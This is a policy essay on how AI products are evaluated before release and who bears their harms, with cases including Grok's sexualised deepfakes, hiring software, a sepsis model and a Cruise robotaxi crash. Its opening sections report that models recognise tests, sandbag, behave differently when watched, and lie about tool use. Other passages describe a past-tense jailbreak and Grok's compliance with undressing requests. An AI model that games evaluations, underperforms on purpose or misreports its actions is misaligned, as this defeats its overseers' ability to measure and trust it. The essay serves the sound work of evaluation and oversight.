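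Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one of three measurements of it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of the model complete records of its work and had them judge whether each came from a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the misclassified conversations came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

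The other two measures were based on the model's private reasoning. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, the model explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more loosely about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of test cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

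Tests reveal little about a model's ordinary behaviour if the model usually recognises them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves perfectly when it does. If a developer runs 10,000 tests, only 100 of them measure the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its ordinary failure rate is about 3 in 100, a hundred times higher than the 3 in 10,000 the developer would calculate from the full set.

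Nobody knows how close real models come to this. The detection figures show that GPT-5.2 can spot a test when asked to look for one, but they don't show whether it would notice unprompted and then act on it. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models deliberately did worse on tests (called sandbagging) and others in which models acted differently in training and in deployment. They caution that these results may not carry over to real use. They also say that models now more often tell tests from real use, so this problem is getting worse.

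Finally, testers can only test what occurs to them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that developers may not foresee many of the tasks people will use a general-purpose model for. They may not foresee how people will word requests either. Researchers got past some models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, so repeating its existing tests would not have measured the fault that made it withdraw the update.

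### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to address all of these problems by testing the new model on real conversations. They took conversations people had had with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from lying about the use of tools to encouraging emotional dependence. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was out, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

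The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, and the company first removed information that could identify them. The sample excluded chats from business customers, requests from outside software, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file.

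The researchers made their forecasts for the three older models when the results already existed, so GPT-5.4 was the proper test. They registered forecasts for it, along with the rules for scoring them, on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls these pre-registered without mentioning that they were made after the release.

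The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It could be compared with the Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no failures and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

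Predicting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. But some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were far off. The table shows two of the best forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
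|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the simulation predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, while assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three. In the last row, the simulation was off by a factor of 21. The fourth row is more worrying for anyone who wants to release a companion app, because the simulation predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage dependence, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

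The results did not support the researchers' main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The researchers explain that many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, which makes "no change" hard to beat, and that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to foresee big changes, but before release they don't know which rates will change, so they can't decide to trust the simulation only for those.

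The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the Challenging Prompts do is also weak. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the March forecasts would have arisen by chance about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the team corrected a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues are more candid about these results than most companies are about their own tests. They published all three and say that the last one does not count as confirmation.

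To find out where the errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the gap arose because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be much better.

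The method can also find faults that nobody was looking for. The habit of using the browser as a calculator first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. This is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. If the search catches anything that appears at least ten times, the sample was large enough to rule out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. A fault just below that rate would occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

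Replaying conversations largely removed the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

### Agents that use tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run code or send requests over the internet. Replaying that task to test a new model is difficult because the files and websites have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be worse, since it could leak data or break something during the test.

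Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A GPT-5.4 model then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of it.

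This shows that the simulated tools looked real to GPT-5.4, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts for agents are accurate. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For the new model, GPT-5.5, they published forecasts but not the later outcomes. The judge and the simulated tools also both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed the simulation's flaws. OpenAI's engineers are also an unusual group of users.

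### Past users as a source of evidence

A developer can only replay conversations it already has. The safety evidence for GPT-5.4 came from people's conversations with GPT-5.2, so demand for one product produced the evidence about the next. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI can therefore test a new chatbot far better than a start-up can.

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations for each model, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. The predictions from the older chats were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. That is useful to an auditor, though nobody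 has checked whether the method works as well for other companies' models.

A new kind of product, such as ChatGPT's adult mode, may have no suitable past conversations to replay. OpenAI presumably has records of explicit requests that ended in refusals, but it can't have records of months of erotic chat with a model that engaged in it. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer in this position has to rely on red-teaming, volunteers and a small first stage of release, and should have less confidence in its forecast than OpenAI had for GPT-5.4.

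The method also works poorly for rare faults, even when a company has plenty of data. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just under that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. The developer can ignore such a fault if it only produces silly answers, but needs another kind of evidence if it helps people plan murders.

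### Recalls of cleared medical devices

Medicine has a public record of what happens after a regulator clears AI products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 devices that the agency had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for 182 recalls in total. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls.

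Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the FDA's faster route, which nearly all the AI devices had used. Devices with no reported clinical validation (a test on existing patient data or in a new trial) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty.

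The FDA had asked for very little evidence before clearing these devices, so the study does not prove that formal clearance achieves little. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the faster route does not require a new trial on patients. Among the cleared devices, those with better evidence had fewer recalls, which is a reason to ask for more evidence.

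The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many faulty devices the FDA turned away, or how many faults manufacturers repaired because they knew they would have to apply. Most devices (96.6%) went their first year without a recall. That number may make the devices look more reliable than they were, because Lee and colleagues could not count faults that a manufacturer fixed with an ordinary software update. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

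The link between clinical evidence and recalls is less certain than the 2.8 suggests. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found a similar raw difference. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only devices. After allowing for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device had a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Better evidence probably helps, but these data are consistent with a large effect or almost none.

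Ren and colleagues also found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, such as people not using the software as its maker expected. A manufacturer will not find such problems by testing its algorithm on a hospital's stored scans, because nobody uses the device in those tests. This evaluation gap looks much like the one for chatbots.

### What a record of forecasts could settle

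Tests are most convincing when they find something. When Astra broke into a hardened browser, that one success showed that the model had the capability, and this would be true even if the test was artificial, Astra recognised it as a test, or a hundred other attempts had failed. A test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have held back. Tests are least convincing as proof that a model will do something less than once in ten million conversations. The developer would need about 30 million realistic trials without a failure, and a model that didn't recognise them as trials.

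Ordinary misbehaviour falls between these extremes. It is common enough to count but too varied for a developer to foresee by reasoning alone. Some people trust tests before release to catch it, and others would rather watch a small group of users, but they could measure how well the tests predict it. Before each release, a developer could publish a forecast with an expected rate and a margin of error for each kind of misbehaviour, and lodge a copy with someone outside the company. A month after release, it would publish the real rates, measured in the same way, along with any serious incidents that no test had predicted, including those in internal use.

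Williams and colleagues have shown that this is possible, but their evidence comes from one release by one company, which chose when to publish it. Twenty releases from several companies would be much stronger evidence. If the forecasts are clearly more accurate than assuming each model will behave like the last, and most real rates fall within the stated margins, developers could rely on tests for faults of this kind and shorten the early stages of release. If assuming no change keeps proving more accurate, a small first release is probably a better way to learn the rates, and developers should spend less effort on predicting them and more on noticing harm early.

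A record of past releases could not settle the argument about the risk of disaster. Even if new models were no more dangerous than earlier ones, thirty releases without a disaster would not rule out a risk of up to 3/30, or one in ten, for each new release.

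## When the people harmed are not the buyers

Replaying old conversations can show how often a chatbot encourages its users to rely on it. This method works less well for detecting harm to people outside the conversation, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads. Sales figures don't reflect harm to her at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million buyers each value a service at $30 a month and pay $20 for it. Running the service costs the developer $5 million a month. One user in a thousand uses it in a way that harms five other people, by $10,000 each. Every month, the buyers gain

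1,000,000 × ($30 − $20) = $10 million

and the developer keeps $15 million of the $20 million they pay. Everyone else loses

1,000 × 5 × $10,000 = $50 million

so society is $25 million a month worse off.

A developer that requires only proof of demand before release would see a million happy customers and a large profit whether each victim lost $100,000 or nothing. Each buyer compares $30 of value with a price of $20, and neither figure includes the victims' losses. Some buyers would leave if they knew about the harm, but 999 in every 1,000 never cause any and may never hear of it. Demand is even more misleading when a buyer is paying for the harm itself. A fraudster may value the service at $5,000 a month because it helps him steal from other people.

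Withholding the product would end the harm, but a safeguard may do better. Suppose one costs the developer $2 million a month and prevents 90% of the harm without bothering ordinary users. The table shows the monthly result in millions of dollars.

| | No safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +10 | +10 |
| Developer | +15 | +13 |
| Other people | −50 | −5 |
| Total | −25 | +18 |

The safeguard makes society $43 million a month better off and the developer $2 million worse off, so the developer has no financial reason to add it.

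An evidence gate does not correct this if the tests cover only the user's experience. The service could give accurate answers, treat its users politely and protect their data while 5,000 other people a month lose $10,000 each. A survey of satisfied users would also miss the students who lose out by staying off TikTok and outsiders a model harms during testing.

### The people in Grok's pictures

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added image editing with its Grok chatbot to X, the social network it owned. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok's public account posted the result. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. A person could be targeted without ever having used Grok or X. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford University researcher, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake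 images* that other people can post pictures of you or your child even if you have no account.

Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that just over three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

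The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexual, and neither estimate measures how many of the adults had consented. Even if the woman had consented in nine-tenths of the 1.8 million images, 180,000 would still have been made without consent.

The measures of demand looked excellent. X's head of product said that four days in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Reuters reported in *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) that Grok's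 share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason, and the publicity may have helped too. These figures therefore don't show that people came to make sexual images, but a developer that looked only at demand would still have had no reason to stop.

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but X was now charging for the ability to make them. Virginia later alleged that the change raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in one day, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The following week, X said it would stop the account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In February, Reuters found that the separate Grok chatbot still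 made them. Virginia's investigators say they could still get Grok to sexualise ordinary photographs shortly before the state sued on 23 November.

A pre-release test would have easily found the problem. One worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025 and that Grok complied with about 90% of them. At close to that rate, a tester with photographs of five consenting colleagues would almost certainly have seen Grok undress at least one of them. Testing for images of children is harder, because making them is a crime in many countries even for a tester. But if a tool undresses nearly any adult on request, testers can expect that it might do the same to children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly told management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. The companies therefore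 had evidence before the launch, but seem to have had nobody willing and able to stop it.

X was probably also obliged to look for the problem. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making a significant change (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to report on the risks of a new function before deploying it, if the function would have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to Vergnolle (2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*), X had submitted three annual risk reports, but none assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as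 a "low risk item".

These duties did not produce a quick decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January and was still considering in October whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made within the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots, though it did get the company to add restrictions there. The Commission's case was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Malaysia and Indonesia had acted faster by temporarily banning Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

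### Job applicants and screening software

The people in Grok's pictures could see what had happened to them, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's software usually can't tell why, or even that software made the decision.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that employers make the hiring decisions.

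In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday* to continue, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective claim by applicants aged 40 or over, and that July she included people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. These rulings let the claim proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

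Employers notice when hiring software recommends bad candidates, because they have to work with the people they hire. But if the software rejects a good 55-year-old and enough other good people apply, the employer loses nothing and never finds out. An employer can therefore be satisfied with a product that treats older applicants unfairly.

A test for such unfairness would compare selection rates. If the software recommends 20% of applicants under 40 and 12% of those over 40, the ratio is

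0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring. A low ratio helps the developer see where to look for discrimination, but doesn't prove it, because the two groups may differ in relevant experience. Workday could run this test on past applications before releasing a new version. Each employer would then have to repeat it, because the software may behave differently with different requirements and applicants.

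Since 2023, New York City has required some employers to have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity before they use an automated tool to screen candidates. The law does not require a ratio for age or disability, so a tool could pass the audit and still discriminate by age, as the older applicants in Mobley allege. Few employers seem to publish even the required figures. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

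### Patients and the Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records, offered its customers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Patients had no say in the choice, but a hospital could check how well the model worked by comparing its risk scores with what happened to patients.

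Researchers at the University of Michigan eventually did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them involving sepsis, and measured the model's "area under the curve", the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

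At the alert level the hospital used, the model would have flagged 18% of stays, or about 6,900. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. It would have interrupted doctors and nurses thousands of times, and they would still have had to find most cases themselves. The study does not show how many patients suffered as a result, because staff could diagnose sepsis without an alert. It also covers only one health system, and a model can do better elsewhere.

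Wong and colleagues found this weakness using only stored records, so a test before release could have found it without putting any patient at risk. Epic had tested the model on data from three health systems, but no law required an independent test at new hospitals, and the FDA had not reviewed the model before it reached customers. Hospitals had bought it as part of a large records system, so its wide adoption was poor evidence that anyone had checked its accuracy.

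Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis and the data the model relied on, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. In January 2025 a federal rule began requiring makers of certified health records software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested such models. That information would have helped a hospital ask why nobody outside Epic had checked the figures, but a disclosure rule does not require anyone to do that check.

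### The pedestrian in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

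She had not hired the car, and no number of satisfied passengers would have revealed the fault. Ordinary test-driving would probably have missed it too. Cruise later estimated that such a crash, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is between 5% and 39%.

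Cruise could have found the fault by using a dummy on a closed track to test whether the car would stay still after a collision if a person might be underneath it. Engineers may not have thought of that situation, but people who walk in the city might have asked what the car would do after hitting someone.

In this case, California required Cruise to test its cars and certify that they were safe before it could get a permit for driverless operation, though it did not require this particular test. Three weeks after the crash, the state suspended Cruise's permits, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented the cars' safety and withheld video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and later admitted filing a false report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that relies on the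 company for evidence of harm also needs an independent way to get it, such as direct access to the car's recordings.

### Making the developer pay

The simplest remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm. In the opening example, a developer that owed its victims $50 million a month would turn a $15 million profit into a $35 million loss. If it bought the $2 million safeguard, it would owe only $5 million and make $8 million. Liability would therefore give it a reason to do what is best for everyone, even if the government did not know that the safeguard existed.

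*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains when liability works better than safety rules and when it fails. Its advantages are that companies usually know more than officials about their own risks and how to reduce them, and that courts have to act only when harm has happened, while regulators must check every company. But liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm if it can't afford to pay for all the harm it might do, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concludes that society will often need both liability and safety rules.

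Liability works fairly well for the Cruise accident. There was one victim, the car that dragged her was known, and the parent company had plenty of money. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. A court could do much less for a patient whose sepsis a model missed, because the patient would have to learn about the score and show that an alert would have changed the treatment. A rejected applicant may not suspect anything. Mobley has come further than most because he noticed a pattern over many applications and could seek to combine his claim with other people's.

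The people in Grok's images have a clearer injury, but responsibility for it is still disputed. The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* reports that in August 2026 the US Justice Department argued that only the users who asked for the images should be blamed. Users who ask for illegal pictures do deserve blame, but many are anonymous, and suing them one at a time would do little to change a tool that complies with nearly every request. When the British MP Jess Asato sued over sexualised images of herself, the company answered that obviously fictitious AI material cannot breach a person's right to privacy.

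Virginia and Oregon instead sued under consumer protection laws. They allege that the companies misled customers by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. If the states win, a court could order it to change its practices and give up profits. But the case rests on what the company told its users, so a rival that made no such promise might escape a similar claim even if it did the same harm to the people in the pictures.

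### Testing and liability together

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) use an economic model in which nobody can be sure beforehand what harm an algorithm will do to third parties. They find that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. But if tests are cheap, mandatory testing for harm to others comes close to that outcome when developers are also liable, even if they can't pay for the worst cases.

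A simple example with invented numbers shows why the two work better together. A developer with $50 million in assets expects to earn $15 million from a product. There is an 8% chance that the product will do $20 million of harm to others and a 2% chance that it will do $1 billion. On average it does

0.08 × $20 million + 0.02 × $1 billion = $21.6 million

of harm, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer can't pay more than it has. It expects to owe

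0.08 × $20 million + 0.02 × $50 million = $2.6 million

and releases the product even though it is fully liable in law.

Suppose the law requires a $1 million test that would reveal the billion-dollar fault in time, and forbids release if the test finds it. The average harm then falls to $1.6 million, and the developer can afford whatever it may owe. If the developer could also remove the smaller fault for $1 million, liability would give it a reason to do so. If the law required the test but didn't impose liability, the developer would save the money and leave the smaller fault in place, and the victims would bear the harm.

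The result depends on a test that catches the worst harm, and for some AI risks no such test exists. It also depends on victims being able to prove their claims. In job screening, a mandatory test could help applicants do this by giving them selection ratios, which they now have to sue to get.

### Who decides what to test

The law can also require an impact assessment, in which a developer or customer works out before release who might be harmed and how it will protect them. An assessment of Grok should have included anyone with a photograph online. An assessment of the sepsis model should have included patients whose sepsis the model misses and patients whom staff neglect while answering false alarms.

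X's reports show how a company can make such an assessment almost useless by leaving out the risky product. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot omit services they have built in. A regulator also has to be willing to enforce the duty before there is a scandal. In October 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of its Instagram Instants feature before launching it. The investigation may show whether the duty has any practical effect.

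Non-users often know what an impact assessment should cover. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies to them as much as to customers. A ward nurse knows what happens when an alarm sounds 30 times in a shift, and an older applicant knows how a gap in a CV can reveal age or illness. A developer could pay such people to help choose the tests, and let them publish their objections if it releases the product despite them.

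A vote on the release itself is harder to organise. Nobody can assemble everyone whose photograph is online, and the hospital licensing cases show how competitors can exploit a right to object. Objectors can also be heard and then overruled. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco, despite objections from city officials and the fire department, which had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in its way. The fire department complained mostly about blocked roads and emergency scenes, so accepting its complaints might not have revealed the fault that injured the pedestrian, but a slower expansion would have exposed fewer people to that fault.

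Sometimes the developer can leave the decision to the person at risk. An image tool could refuse to sexualise a real person unless that person has proved their identity, shown that they are an adult, and agreed. A developer that doesn't want the trouble of checking identities can refuse all such requests, which would take away very little that users had a right to.

Surveys suggest that most people would accept some delay for safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Gallup, 2025) reports that about 80% of American adults preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer such rules. In a separate question, 72% wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. The first question mentioned a downside of the rules, which many surveys leave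 out, but it combined safety with data security and did not say what people would have to wait for.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked 2,000 American adults about a stronger policy. 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is "proven safe and controllable". The question was about developing a hypothetical technology, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks about a sepsis alarm or an image editor. A survey about such products could ask whether people would wait six months for a useful one while its maker tested it for harm to people who will never use it.

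## What waiting costs and whether a release can be undone

Someone who waits six months for a useful product loses whatever it would have done for them in that time. A developer can therefore err by withholding a beneficial product as well as by releasing a harmful one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would bring $10 million of benefit a month, and that its developer could spend three months testing it first. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, and testing would find half of such flaws in time to fix them. Waiting then costs $30 million. If the flaw would do *L* of damage, waiting prevents on average

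0.10 × 0.5 × *L* = 0.05*L*

so it pays only if *L* is more than $600 million.

Now suppose the developer could withdraw the product so quickly that a flaw did only 5% of that damage. Waiting would prevent

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 × *L* = 0.0025*L*

and it would pay only if the flaw could have done more than $12 billion of damage without the rollback. If *L* is $1 billion, the average cost of releasing at once is $100 million without a rollback and $5 million with one. Testing first, without a rollback, costs $80 million: $30 million for the delay and $50 million for the flaws that the tests miss. In this example a good rollback is worth far more than the tests.

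The example probably overstates the cost of waiting, because most new models replace an older version. If people already get $9 million a month from the old version, a three-month delay costs them only $3 million, and the two thresholds fall to $60 million and $1.2 billion. But some benefits can't be postponed. A programmer who waits three months for a better assistant loses three months of convenience, while a patient who needs the new model could die during the wait.

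The example also assumes that testing and rollback deal with the same flaws equally well. A fault that users notice within an hour is easy to roll back, and testers would often have noticed it too. If a chatbot slowly makes people dependent, the problem can get past the tests and then go unnoticed for a year. A developer that has rolled back crashes quickly therefore shouldn't assume the 5% figure applies to dependence.

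A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the losses. The $30 million might be $30 each for a million customers, while the flaw might ruin the lives of a few hundred people who never bought the product. Someone could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the developer may make that trade for those people.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide is the best-known case of releasing something harmful. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, was still asking the company that wanted to sell it there for better evidence of safety when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961.

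The American delay in approving thalidomide worked partly because other countries had not waited. Kelsey's questions kept the drug off the American market for 14 months, and in that time children born in Europe showed that it caused birth defects. If every country had waited, regulators would not have had that evidence and would have needed tests on pregnant animals, which companies did not routinely do.

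Congress responded in 1962 by making approval harder. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and now they also had to show that it worked. The new law removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for deciding and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. But the FDA had stopped thalidomide under the old law, as Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for requiring proof of safety before sale, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the extra requirements of 1962 did more good than harm.

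Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure that cost. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used figures from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962 as well, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He then estimated that patients lost much more by going without good new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug spending.

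Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile in a libertarian magazine, reports his further findings that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and cost $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also found that it had not reduced the proportion of new drugs that did not work. If that is right, the evidence requirement kept out good and bad drugs alike.

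Peltzman's study got a hostile reception. Moore and Green, allies of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, wrote in 1973 that it still showed "signs of life" because of "necessitous proponents". A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for several attempts to judge whether the FDA was too lenient or too strict in approving drugs.

Stronger reasons to doubt the model are that it rests on 15 years of data and that it attributes to the law everything it can't otherwise explain. Companies and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law. Chemists might also have been running out of easy discoveries, though Peltzman partly answers this by pointing out that British companies should have run out too. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

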